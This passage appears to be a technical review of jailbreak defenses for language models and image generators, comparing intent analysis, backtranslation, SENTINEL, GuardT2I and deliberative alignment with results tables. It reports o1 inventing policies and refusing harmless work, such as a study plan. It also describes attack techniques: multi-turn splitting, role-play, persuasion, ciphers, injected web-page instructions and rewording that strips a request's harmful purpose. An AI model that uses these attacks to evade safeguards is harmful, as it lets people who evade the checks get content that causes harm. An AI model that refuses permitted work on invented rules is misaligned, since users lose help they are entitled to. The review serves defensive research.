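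An attacker can also spread a request over several messages, none of which looks harmful alone. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate intent analyzer that reads the full conversation. It labels the user's intent malicious or benign, names the topic in a few words and gives its reasons. Its instructions are to judge the user's underlying aim, because harmless requests can also contain typical jailbreak patterns.

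The analyzer votes several times. If neither label leads by at least two votes, it receives the request again along with the competing reasons. But Zhao and colleagues report setting the sampling temperature, which controls how much outputs vary, to zero. If that applied to the analyzer, its votes would have been nearly identical, so taking several would have added little.

The full system answers a request labeled malicious with a decoy, a harmless answer written to look harmful, so that an automated attacker stops searching. Zhao and colleagues also tested the analyzer alone, with an ordinary refusal in place of the decoy. The table shows the attack success rates they measured on GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over four sets of harmful requests.

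| Defense | Attack using single messages | Attack over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 91% |
| Intent analyzer with refusal | 55% | 66% |
| Intent analyzer with decoy | 37% | 57% |
| Filter on the target model's answers | 46% | 15% |

The analyzer helped, but most attacks still succeeded when it simply refused. In a larger test of 3,817 harmful requests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from August 2025, it reduced the multi-turn attack's success rate only from 88.7% to 86.6%. Zhao and colleagues argue that a refusal doesn't stop an iterative attacker, who can reword the request and try again. As with the rewording attack on Intention Analysis, these rates count success over a whole search, so the analyzer may have caught most individual attempts.

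### Choices for a builder

One call can be enough if the model writes down the user's intention before it answers. The one-call version of Intention Analysis doesn't require this, so a builder who wants a single call should either require it in the instruction or train the model to do it, as Yeo and colleagues did. Two calls take longer, but they let ordinary code run between them. That code can stop the exchange if the stated intention is missing or badly formed, and save the intention so someone can later check how the model interpreted the request.

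The choice of judge seems to matter more than the choice of model that writes the restatement. When Zhang and colleagues had Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B analyze intentions for each other, attack success rates changed by less than one percentage point. In Zhao and colleagues' full system, replacing a small analyzer, GPT-4.1-nano, with GPT-5 lowered the attack success rate only from 21% to 19%. A small analyzer may therefore be good enough for ordinary prose, but it still has to be able to read any cipher or rare language that the target model can.

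A sensible default is to use the model that most reliably refuses plain harmful requests as the judge, and to give it the restatement without the original message. The Qwen result is the main reason for this, but no experiment has compared the same judge with and without the original message, so builders should test both. Hiding the message also removes context that may matter, such as evidence that the user has a legitimate purpose.

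A chat service should restate the whole conversation, because the last message may only be a request to continue. None of these papers measured how much this adds over reading the last message alone. Splitting long inputs, as SAID does, could hide a request that builds up over several turns, since it may not appear in any one part. Summarizing the whole conversation as well as its parts would cover both requests contained in one part and requests spread across several. Even so, a check on the user's side of the conversation is unlikely to stop a persistent multi-turn attacker. The answer filter did much better in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, probably because a successful attack has to produce a harmful answer, even when no single message reveals the harm.

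## Inferring the request from the model's own response

A harmful answer usually reveals what the user asked for, even when the user's message hid it. Backtranslation, which Wang, Bai and colleagues published in February 2024, works backward from a draft answer to infer a request that could have produced it. Despite the name, it doesn't involve a second language.

### Draft, guess, ask again

The defense has five steps:

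1. The target model drafts an answer to the user's message. If the draft is a refusal, the user gets a fixed refusal message and the remaining steps don't run.
2. An inferring model reads the draft, without the user's message, and guesses what request it answers. If several requests would fit, its instructions are to give the most harmful one.
3. A filter checks whether the guess fits the draft. If it doesn't, the user gets the draft.
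4. The target model responds to the guessed request as if a user had sent it.
5. If that response is a refusal, the user gets the fixed refusal message. Otherwise the user gets the original draft.

The second response is only a test, so the target model can stop writing it as soon as it is clearly a refusal or an answer. Honest users whose requests pass the test get the same answer they would have had without the defense, which isn't possible with paraphrasing. This defense, like SAID, relies on the target model's own tendency to refuse, but Chen, Liu and colleagues summarize the user's message, which the attacker wrote.

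In one example, an attack turned a request for a plan to steal from a charity into a role-play about a heist. A paraphrase of this prompt kept the heist, and GPT-3.5 wrote the plan. The inferring model used the undefended draft response to produce a request to steal from a "high-value target", which GPT-3.5 refused. This restatement was not very accurate, because it left out the charity, but it showed the harm.

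An attacker chooses every word of the message, including words meant to mislead a paraphraser or an intent analyzer, but can influence the draft only through instructions that the target model follows. To be useful to the attacker, the draft must also contain the harmful content, which points to the request. The harmfulness signals that *HARC* measured during harmful answers support this. An attacker can still ask for the answer in a cipher that the inferring model can't read, and attackers who test their attempts against the whole defended system do better.

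Asking for the most harmful request that fits the response makes the guess more likely to show the harm, but it also creates false alarms. An explanation of how locks work could answer a locksmith's question or a burglar's, and the inferring model has to guess the burglar's. The filter in step 3 does little to prevent this, because the explanation fits both questions.

Matching phrases to detect refusals causes false alarms here, as it does in SAID. The list that Wang and colleagues use includes "illegal" and even "Hello!", and it is also applied to the first draft, so a correct answer about the law can turn into a refusal before the defense has inferred anything. The list also blocks harmful drafts that carry a legal warning, so it may contribute to the results below. A developer today could use a small classifier instead.

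### A filter that fails open

Sometimes the inferring model guesses a request that has little to do with the draft. If the target model happens to refuse that request, a harmless user gets a refusal for no reason. The filter tries to catch these cases by measuring how likely the target model would be to write the draft in response to the guess. It computes the average

l = (1/N) · Σ log P(oᵢ | s′, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁)

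where *s′* is the guessed request, *oᵢ* is the *i*-th token of the draft and *N* is 150, so only the first 150 tokens count. If *l* is below a threshold, the defense ignores the guess and returns the draft. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at −2. Since e⁻² is about 0.135, a draft passes as a match if its tokens have a typical (geometric mean) probability of at least 13.5%. A threshold of −1 requires about 37%.

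The threshold test used Vicuna-13B and 50 harmful requests, each of which another model had repeatedly reworded. Answer quality is the average rating, from 1 to 10, that GPT-4 gave to answers to 80 harmless prompts.

| Setting | Defense success | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 8% | 6.80 |
| Backtranslation, no filter | 94% | 6.11 |
| Threshold of −2 | 94% | 6.34 |
| Threshold of −1 | 90% | 6.40 |

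With a threshold of −2, the filter recovered a third of the lost quality without any measured loss of protection. The stricter threshold recovered slightly more but let through two more attacks out of 50, which could be chance. Most of the quality loss remained in both cases, so mismatched guesses were probably not the main cause. The filter would not remove the other two kinds of false alarms.

The filter makes the defense fail open. When the inferring model misreads a harmful draft, the match will probably be poor, and the user gets the draft without any further check. A safer design would ask for a second guess, or send the draft to an ordinary answer filter, before releasing it.

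Using the target model to measure the match could make a correct guess look wrong, because a model that reliably refuses the guessed request should assign a very low probability to a helpful answer. Averaging over 150 tokens mostly solves this, because each token's probability depends on the draft so far, so the rest of the answer is no longer unlikely once it has begun. If the first five tokens each had a log-probability of −10, they would lower the average by only 0.33. But a draft in a strange persona or format could stay unlikely throughout, and the filter would then be more likely to release it.

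The calculation needs token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 without the filter for this reason.

### Results against attackers unaware of the defense

The next table gives defense success rates against attacks that Wang and colleagues prepared without the defense in place. In the self-rating column, the target model rates the harmfulness of its own draft, and the defense blocks drafts with a high rating.

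| Attack | Target model | No defense | Paraphrase | Self-rating | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-token strings | Vicuna-13B | 8% | 84% | 30% | 98% |
| Repeated rewording | Vicuna-13B | 8% | 80% | 32% | 94% |
| Repeated rewording | GPT-3.5 | 36% | 78% | 66% | 88% |
| Role-play refined by search (AutoDAN) | Vicuna-13B | 4% | 30% | 12% | 96% |
| Role-play refined by search (AutoDAN) | Llama-2-13B | 40% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
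| Persuasive prompts | GPT-3.5 | 8% | 38% | 30% | 70% |

Backtranslation outperformed paraphrasing most on role-play attacks against Vicuna, probably because the model that infers the request never sees the role-play text. Backtranslation also blocked more than 90% of the attacks on Vicuna built from each of ten hand-written templates. Paraphrasing did worse than no defense on one of those templates.

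Persuasive prompts, which argue for an answer instead of hiding the request, were the hardest to block. GPT-3.5 answered 92% of them at the first attempt, and the later steps blocked about two-thirds of those answers. The grading was stricter for these prompts, because any harmfulness rating above the minimum counted as a failure, while only the maximum did for the others. Persuasive prompts may also lead the model to write milder answers, so that the request inferred from them seems milder too, which could explain part of the gap.

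A much simpler defense did better against these prompts. Showing GPT-3.5 a single example of a refusal before the user's message blocked 90% of the persuasive prompts and 98% of the repeatedly reworded ones. On Vicuna, however, it blocked only 22% of the refined role-play attacks, while backtranslation blocked 96%. Inferring the request may therefore add little protection for a model that already responds well to such an example.

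The self-rating column helps show whether guessing the request is necessary, since both methods start from the same draft. Wang and colleagues argue that safety training has already taught the model to refuse harmful requests, while rating harm is an extra task. That is plausible for Vicuna, which rated most ordinary prompts as unethical or illegal until the threshold was raised to the maximum score. The argument has little bearing on a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers. On Llama-2, self-rating was about as good as backtranslation against two of the three attacks.

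The choice of inferring model made little difference. With Vicuna-13B as the target, defense success rates were between 92% and 98% whether GPT-3.5, Llama-2-13B or Vicuna-13B itself inferred the request. Small differences between these rates mean little, because with Vicuna as both target and inferring model, the rate against refined role-play attacks was 96% in the main test and 92% in this one.

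### Few re-tests on newer models

All of these target models date from 2023, and later evaluations have mostly omitted the method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues left it out of their July 2026 comparison of eleven defenses. Shen and colleagues list it as a defense in *PandaGuard* but describe it as translating content across languages, which would be a form of paraphrasing.

The most recent evidence comes from *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026), which studies the order in which a tester should try 30 known attacks. In a test where backtranslation defended GPT-5.2, letting a language model choose the order, instead of ranking attacks by their past success, raised the success rate of the first attempt by 19 percentage points. The first attempt must therefore have succeeded on at least 19% of requests despite the defense. When a language model chose the order and there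 was no defense, the first attempt succeeded on 39%.

This is only a lower bound, and it doesn't show how much backtranslation helped. It does rule out protection close to the 94% to 98% that Vicuna had, at least against a tester who picks an attack to suit the request. The size of the gain also suggests that the defense stops some kinds of attack much better than others, since an attack's past success without a defense had become a poor predictor of whether it would work.

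### Matching the answer to the prompt as the model writes

Backtranslation can't check anything until the target model has written a draft. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SENTINEL, which checks the answer while the target model is still writing it. SENTINEL picks out the parts of the prompt and the answer that share a meaning, rather than restating the request in a sentence, on the theory that an answer reflects the real request and little of the disguise around it.

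SENTINEL first cuts the prompt and the answer so far into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens. For each window, it averages the target model's internal representations of the tokens and scales the result to length one. It then looks for two sets of weights, *p* over the prompt windows and *q* over the answer windows, that minimize

pᵀCq − α(pᵀAp + qᵀBq)

Here *C* holds the squared distances between prompt windows and answer windows, *A* those among the prompt windows, and *B* those among the answer windows. The weights in each set add up to one. The first term is small when the weight is on prompt and answer windows that are close in meaning. Minimizing it alone would put all the weight on the closest pair. The terms in parentheses favor spreading the weight over windows that differ from one another, and α, which Chen, Wang and colleagues set to 0.25, controls how strongly.

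Each token gets the average weight of the windows that contain it. SENTINEL makes five shortened texts, each by dropping the tokens whose weight is below a different cutoff, and keeps the two texts that differ most. It runs both through the target model and measures how far each lies along the refusal direction, which is computed by the same subtraction of averages as the harmfulness direction described earlier. If the average of the two scores is too high, generation stops and the user gets a refusal.

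The threshold for "too high" is

τ = μ + 2σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on a set of harmless prompts. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 97.5% of harmless prompts fall below τ. SENTINEL runs this check after every 10 tokens, at most 10 times.

The matching usually identifies the right words. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how often a word from the original request outscored a word from the disguise, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was close to 100% for odd-token strings and refined role-play. For another role-play attack, with elaborate characters, it was about 90% on Llama-2-7B and 75% on Vicuna-7B. Vicuna often described the character instead of fulfilling the request, so its answer revealed less about what the user wanted.

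The extraction also matters for the final decision. When Chen, Wang and colleagues scored the full text along the refusal direction, many jailbreaks scored similarly to harmless prompts. Scoring only the extracted parts moved the jailbreaks well to the harmful side and left the harmless prompts about where they were.

### SENTINEL's results

The main test used seven attacks with 300 cases each. The table shows the average attack success rate across the seven attacks, along with over-refusal on ordinary requests and on harmless requests that sound harmful. Arrows show the change from no defense to SENTINEL.

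| Target model | Attack success | Refusals, ordinary requests | Refusals, harmful-sounding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4% → 2.4% | 0.9% → 3.1% | 15.8% → 34.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.4% → 1.9% | 0.8% → 3.1% | 7.4% → 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.5% → 2.9% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 1.7% → 24.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 54.4% → 4.4% | 0.5% → 2.1% | 5.3% → 20.8% |

The highest attack success rate was 7.3%, for repeated rewording against Vicuna. SENTINEL raised refusals of ordinary requests by between one and just over two percentage points, about as much as expected from the threshold rule. It refused a much larger share of harmful-sounding requests, because a threshold set on ordinary prompts doesn't limit refusals of these. Other strong defenses often refused even more of them. Circuit breakers, a method that retrains the model to scramble its internal state when it starts producing harmful content,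 refused 67.9% on Mistral. But on Llama-2, a defense that only adds optimized text to the prompt refused 23.5% and still held average attack success to 4.2%.

One of the seven attacks splits the request into fragments that the model has to reassemble. The small models were bad at this, and without a defense the attack succeeded only 12% to 17% of the time. SENTINEL cut that to between 2% and 5%. A defense that reads only the prompt would have to reassemble the fragments itself. SENTINEL reads the response, after the target model has reassembled them and written the result in fluent English.

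Chen, Wang and colleagues also compared SENTINEL with Intention Analysis on two models from 2024. On Llama-3.1-8B, odd-token strings succeeded slightly less often against the two-call version of Intention Analysis (1.0%) than against SENTINEL (2.3%), but refined role-play succeeded much more often (9.3% versus 0.3%). Qwen-2.5-14B showed the same pattern, with role-play succeeding 12.0% of the time against Intention Analysis and 0.3% against SENTINEL. When the role-play is long, the model may carry out the request during the call that is supposed to analyze it. In one example, the model named the intention correctly and then wrote the harmful text inside its analysis. The second call refused, so a service that showed users only the final response would have been safe in that case.

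### How far the robustness tests go

Chen, Wang and colleagues then attacked SENTINEL on Vicuna-7B with full access to the model. They added 20 adjustable positions to the prompt and directly tuned the numerical values of those positions, which gives more freedom than choosing real words. They tuned the values both to make the model comply and to make SENTINEL rank the words of the request below the words of the disguise.

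When the attacker forced only an agreeable opening, the ranking reversed, but the answers drifted off topic or turned into gibberish, and attack success stayed between 3.0% and 6.7%. When the attacker also forced the answer to stay on the harmful topic, the matching identified the request again, and attack success was between 4.3% and 5.3%. An attacker apparently can't easily prevent the matching from identifying the request and still get a useful answer.

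This tests the decoder more than the judge. The attacker never tried to lower the score along the refusal direction, even though SENTINEL's decision depends on that score and *HARC* found that some disguises suppress the refusal signal. The ten checks, spaced 10 tokens apart, also cover only the first 100 tokens, so they miss harm that first appears later. Checking the whole answer could catch it, but would take more computation and create more chances for a false alarm.

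SENTINEL needs access to the target model's internal state, so it suits a company that runs its own model rather than using one through an API. Each model also needs its own refusal direction and threshold. The tested models don't write a reasoning trace. In a model that does, the first 100 tokens would usually be reasoning, so a developer would have to decide whether to check the trace, the answer or both. A service that streams its output should also hold back text until it has passed a check, since the user could otherwise read harmful text before generation stops.

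### The same idea for image generators

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion first converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that guides the picture. A prompt can look like gibberish to a person and still have nearly the same embedding as an explicit request. *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao et al., 2024) trains a language model to turn the embedding back into text. The training data contained 10 million image captions, some of them explicit, but no attacks.

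The defense then checks the recovered text against a list of banned terms and measures how similar the text is to the original prompt. The recovered text should be almost identical to an ordinary prompt but quite different from a disguised one.

When set to catch 95% of disguised prompts, the system wrongly flagged an average of 19% of harmless ones across six sets of attacks, compared with 28% for OpenAI's moderation tool. The rate ranged from under 1% to 42% depending on the attack, which is too high for a service that blocks every flagged prompt. Yang, Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about the defense faces conflicting demands, because the prompt has to resemble its own plain version without containing explicit words. In their tests, prompts that got past the defense tended to produce much weaker images.

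GuardT2I and backtranslation both check for a mismatch but respond to it in opposite ways. GuardT2I compares the recovered text with the user's prompt and blocks the request if they differ, since it treats the difference as a sign of disguise. Backtranslation compares the guessed request with the draft answer. If they fit poorly, it assumes a decoding mistake and releases the answer. A bad decoder therefore causes GuardT2I to block honest users' image requests, and it can cause backtranslation to release a harmful draft to an attacker.

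## Training a model to reason about safety rules before it answers

The defenses described so far add steps around an already trained target model. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to train o1, builds those steps into the model, as the ROT13 example showed. It needs no second model at run time, but only developers who can train the target model can use it.

### How the training works

The method has six steps:

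1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained only to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It takes a set of prompts, each labeled with a safety category, and puts the part of the safety specification for that category in the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message). The model then writes a reasoning trace and an answer. Since the rules are in view, the trace tends to refer to them.
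3. A reward model, which scores outputs and can also read the rules, grades the results. OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the specification from the prompts but keeps the traces and answers.
5. It fine-tunes the model to produce those traces and answers from the shortened prompts.
6. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model responds to more prompts, the same reward model scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

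Step 4 teaches the model the rules by deleting them from the prompt. A trace in the training data may still cite a deleted rule, so the model can learn to write that trace only by storing the rule in its weights. According to OpenAI's full paper, fine-tuning gives the model a strong starting point for this kind of reasoning, and reinforcement learning then refines it. People don't write any of the traces or answers.

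Older methods also use written rules, but only to label data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people use the rules to compare answers. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model does this. The model being trained sees which answers were preferred and has to infer the rules from them. Suppose a policy allows explaining how a scam works but not writing the scam message. A model that learns from labels sees some scam questions answered and others refused, and it may learn to treat the word "scam" as the reason to refuse. A model that has learned the text of the policy can check whether the request is for an explanation or for the message itself.

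The training recipe has no separate decoding step. o1 could read ROT13 because it was a capable model, and the training taught it to work out the request before deciding whether to answer. In the earlier formula, *d* (the share of disguised requests whose harm becomes visible) therefore depends largely on general ability, while the training more directly affects *r*, the refusal rate once the harm is visible.

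### What changed in o1

OpenAI's main results use two public benchmarks. StrongREJECT combines harmful requests with known jailbreaks. For each request, OpenAI tries every jailbreak and averages the safety of the worst 10% of responses on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure, called goodness@0.1, is harsh. A model that completely resisted 31 of 35 jailbreaks but failed completely on the other four would score zero. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

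The StrongREJECT scores below come from *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which followed OpenAI's protocol. The XSTest figures come from OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1, a report on the model's safety tests.

| Model | StrongREJECT score | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 92.4% |
| o1-preview | 0.66 | 97.6% |
| o1 | 0.88 | 94.0% |

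OpenAI describes o1 as better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts. The improvement on jailbreaks is large, but on XSTest o1 answered only 1.6 percentage points more of the 250 harmless prompts, or about four prompts. The safer conclusion is that o1 was no worse on harmless prompts. It refused more of them than o1-preview did, which suggests that some of o1's gain over o1-preview came from refusing more readily.

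Other test results in the system card are consistent with this. On OpenAI's harder set of prohibited requests, the share of safe responses rose from 71.3% for GPT-4o to 92% for o1. Over-refusal fell most clearly on harmless prompts that combine text and images, of which GPT-4o answered 48% and o1 answered 96%. On harmful prompts of this kind, however, the share of safe responses fell from 99% for GPT-4o to 96% for o1.

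It is harder to say how much of this is due to reasoning about rules, because o1 differs from GPT-4o in many ways. In the same StrongREJECT comparison, Claude 3.5 scored 0.79 without writing a reasoning trace, well above o1-preview. The comparison also included a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on rational and moral preferences, which scored 0.84 on a sample of 100 prompts, close to o1. So a model can score well on these jailbreaks without learning a safety specification.

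The jailbreaks were also at a disadvantage because people had designed them against models without this training, as Mowshowitz notes in *On Deliberative Alignment*. He expects attackers to develop new ones aimed at the reasoning itself. He also guesses that most jailbreaks in circulation would fail if a model simply worked out what the user was asking and checked that against its policy, which is the basic idea of decode-then-judge.

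A model that learns rules by heart can misremember them. OpenAI used a GPT-4o monitor to check about 102,000 o1-series reasoning traces and outputs for signs of deception. In 91 cases, the model had invented a policy and then withheld information because of it. In one example, a user wanted a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. o1 reasoned that admissions offices warn against using AI to cheat, decided that writing the plan would be like doping in sport, and refused. Such cases made up fewer than one in a thousand, but the monitor was designed to detect deception rather than count every mistaken rule.

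### Open versions on small models

OpenAI released neither its training data nor its full specification, so other groups had to write their own. In April 2025, Wang, Tu and colleagues showed in *STAR-1* that a small data set can be enough. They started with about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. They had GPT-4o sort these into eight categories and wrote a policy for each, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They then gave DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, each instruction with the relevant policy, and it wrote a reasoning trace and an answer.

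GPT-4o graded each example on whether it was safe, whether it used only relevant rules and whether its reasoning was sound. Wang, Tu and colleagues kept only the 2,368 examples that scored 10 out of 10 on all three, then removed examples from overrepresented categories and sources until 1,000 remained.

They fine-tuned five small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They used no reinforcement learning, and training the 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. The table shows the share of safe responses before and after training, both on average over four benchmarks and on WildJailbreak, the only benchmark of disguised requests. The last column shows average accuracy on math, coding and knowledge tests.

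| Model size | Average safety | Disguised requests | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8% → 90.3% | 53.2% → 84.8% | 44.2% → 43.0% |
| 7B | 45.4% → 93.3% | 50.0% → 87.6% | 60.4% → 57.4% |
| 8B | 55.7% → 94.6% | 53.2% → 92.8% | 56.3% → 55.2% |
| 14B | 64.5% → 95.6% | 60.0% → 92.8% | 70.2% → 68.8% |
| 32B | 68.4% → 96.1% | 58.4% → 93.6% | 74.8% → 76.1% |

Those are large gains for so little training, but the models had very weak safety behavior to begin with. The training also made them refuse too many harmless requests, as expected when all 1,000 examples were harmful ones. On XSTest, two of the trained models answered only 68.9% of the harmless prompts on average. When Wang, Tu and colleagues added as many as 915 harmless requests with a similar structure to the training data, the models answered 78.1%, but their average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. They still refused more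 than a fifth of harmless prompts, compared with 6% for o1.

Wang, Tu and colleagues also removed the reasoning from the training data and trained models on the answers alone. They did this for models that write a reasoning trace and for ordinary chat models. The next table shows how often the models responded safely to disguised requests.

| Model | Before training | Trained on traces and answers | Trained on answers only |
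|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 1.5B | 53.2% | 84.8% | 63.2% |
| Reasoning model, 7B | 50.0% | 87.6% | 66.4% |
| Reasoning model, 8B | 53.2% | 92.8% | 82.8% |
| Chat model, Qwen 1.5B | 60.4% | 89.6% | 92.8% |
| Chat model, Qwen 7B | 57.2% | 88.8% | 94.8% |
| Chat model, Llama 8B | 73.2% | 87.2% | 99.6% |

The traces helped the reasoning models a lot, especially the smallest, but the chat models did better without them. Wang, Tu and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar reasoning style disrupted what the chat models had already learned about safety. Training only on refusals of harmful requests may instead have taught the chat models to refuse almost everything, which would also produce a score near 100%. Testing this explanation would require over-refusal rates, which the comparison lacks. The comparison does show that a high score against disguised requests doesn't prove that a model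 reasoned its way to the refusal. A later section covers evidence that traces rarely change the decision.

*STAIR* (2025) gives earlier results, with plain requests separated from disguised ones. It compares open reasoning models with and without deliberative alignment, using StrongREJECT scores, where 1 is best. Two of the models appear in both conditions.

| Model | Plain requests | Repeatedly reworded requests | Persuasive prompts that misrepresent the purpose |
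|---|---|---|---|
| OpenO1 | 0.68 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.38 | 0.35 → 0.44 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 → 0.98 | 0.30 → 0.58 | 0.36 → 0.59 |

After training, the distilled DeepSeek model handled plain requests almost perfectly, so *r* was close to one when the request stood alone. Its scores on disguised requests stayed below 0.6, so in many of these it must either have missed the harm or have complied because of the surrounding text. OpenO1 improved considerably on plain requests but hardly at all on reworded ones. A developer who uses the same recipe on a small model should therefore expect much of the gain to be on plain requests, and should test disguised ones separately.

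### Unsafe answers that resemble the old model

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied why models still give harmful answers after learning to reason about rules. They trained six small student models on traces from seven teachers, which were reasoning models of various sizes. All 42 combinations used the 41,000 instructions from which Wang, Tu and colleagues had selected their 1,000.

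Larger teachers gave safer responses themselves, but they didn't reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers clearly damaged their students' general ability. When the 14-billion-parameter student learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its scores on math and knowledge tests fell by about half. Developers therefore need to train the student and measure it, rather than choose a teacher by its safety record alone.

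Pathmanathan and Huang then sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. For a large share of the prompts where a student's single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The students had learned to refuse these requests but did so inconsistently, and their unsafe responses still contained safety reasoning.

To find where the unsafe responses came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with its base model, meaning the same model before this training. They ran the prompt and response through both versions and took the internal representation of the last token, *h*, at the same layer in each. The similarity of the two is

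s = (h_student · h_base) / (‖h_student‖ ‖h_base‖)

which is close to 1 when the lists of numbers point in the same direction. Unsafe responses tended to have higher similarity, and the student's word-by-word probabilities were also closer to the base model's on those responses. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behavior is left over from the base model.

This is plausible, but the evidence doesn't fully support it. The training taught the students to refuse harmful requests, so a response that doesn't refuse will look more like what the base model would write. High similarity could be a sign that the training failed on that response without explaining why.

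The measure is still useful for choosing among responses. The defense samples eight responses and returns the one with the lowest similarity to the base model. On three benchmarks, this cut attack success by an average of 28%, 31% and 35% relative to a single response. A 31% reduction would lower an attack success rate of 20% to about 14%. After further training with reinforcement learning, the reductions were 22%, 35% and 48%.

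Choosing the response in which the model was most confident instead raised attack success by 46% to 87%. Any service that samples several responses and picks the most confident one may therefore be easier to attack.

Besides requiring eight times as much sampling, the method lowered scores by 7.6% on a math test and 11.4% on a knowledge test, compared with sampling a single response. Picking the response least like the base model may also favor refusals, which neither test would detect. The same classifier, Llama Guard 3, filtered the training data, supplied the reward and graded the results, so the student models may have learned its errors.

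Deliberative alignment training helped much more than sampling against an attacker who reworded the request up to eight times. The training cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 18% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but only from 88% to 68% on Llama-3.2-1B. Then choosing among eight responses left the rate at 18% on Qwen and lowered it to 66% on Llama.

### Checking the answer inside the trace

A reasoning trace can also include a draft answer. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to write this draft, check whether it is safe, and only then respond. This approach, called answer-then-check, provides the advantage of backtranslation within a single response.

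Answer-then-check also seems to cause fewer needless refusals than the strongest alternative in its tests. The final model in *STAIR* scored 1.00 on plain StrongREJECT requests, 0.79 on reworded ones and 0.96 on persuasive ones, far above the deliberatively aligned models in the same comparison. But *Reasoned Safety Alignment* found that a *STAIR* model properly handled only 64.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts that sound harmful, against 96.4% for its own answer-then-check model. The averages across several over-refusal tests were 77.0% for the *STAIR* model and 95.0% for answer-then-check. These needless refusals make *STAIR*'s high jailbreak scores much less impressive.

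### Judges that read the policy at run time

A model that has memorized its rules needs retraining when the rules change. Some judge models instead take the rules as input each time. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in October 2025. A developer gives it a written policy and the text to check, and it writes a reasoning trace and then a verdict.

This suits a service with its own rules. A forum for security researchers might allow discussion of malware that a homework helper should block, and both could use the same judge with different policies. The judge also sees the exact text of the policy, so it has less opportunity to invent a rule, as o1 did with the study plan. However, this method requires an additional model call with the whole policy in the prompt, and the judge may still overlook the relevant passage in a long policy.

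A judge given only a policy and a nested story still has to find the real request in the story before it can apply any rule. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* compared its answer-then-check model with the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard on plain requests and three kinds of disguise: repeated rewording, persuasion and nested stories. The answer-then-check model had the best average. A builder using a policy-reading judge can reduce this disadvantage by also giving it a restatement of the request or a draft answer.

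Rules may also be the wrong format for some decisions. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compares written rules with example cases, which it likens to statutes and court precedents. The idea is that a general rule often leaves unclear how it applies in a particular context, and a decided case can show how. Examples might help most with requests that are harmful only because of a detail, such as the wish to avoid the police in the ROT13 request.

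### Letting the model think longer

In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether more reasoning makes a model safer. They attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much computation the models used for reasoning. They didn't train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

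Many of the tasks did not involve harmful content, because Zaremba and colleagues wanted unambiguous rules. In one set, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. In another, the model had to answer a question using a web page into which the attacker had inserted instructions to print a particular word.

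Attack success usually fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer. This held when the attacker filled the prompt with examples of the desired wrong answer, and when another model made up to 25 attempts to find a successful attack. With a fixed amount of reasoning, attackers did better when they used more examples or attempts, so the defender needed more reasoning to resist them.

In some cases attack success rose and then fell as the models reasoned more. With very little reasoning, for instance, the models often failed to follow the instruction to multiply by seven, which accidentally protected them. GPT-3.5's failure to read Base64 had the same effect in 2023. A small increase in reasoning can therefore make a weak model more vulnerable before a larger increase makes it safer.

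On ordinary StrongREJECT jailbreaks, the models' scores also rose almost steadily with the amount of reasoning. Unlike these preset jailbreaks, human attackers can adapt. Forty professional testers tried to get prohibited content from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they were attacking. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tested each level on the 80 prompts collected at the other four.

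| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Successful attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers had to work about twice as hard against the highest level as against the lowest, but they still succeeded about once in 23 attempts. Against attacks borrowed from other levels, most of the benefit had appeared by level 3, and results above that level differed by only one or two prompts out of 80.

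### When the rules leave room

In another test, Zaremba and colleagues gave an attacking model a harmful request and let it write any prompt that might produce useful information on the subject. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned. One of its first steps was typically to remove the harmful purpose from the request. In one example, it turned a request for help hiding a dangerous plan into a general question about privacy technology.

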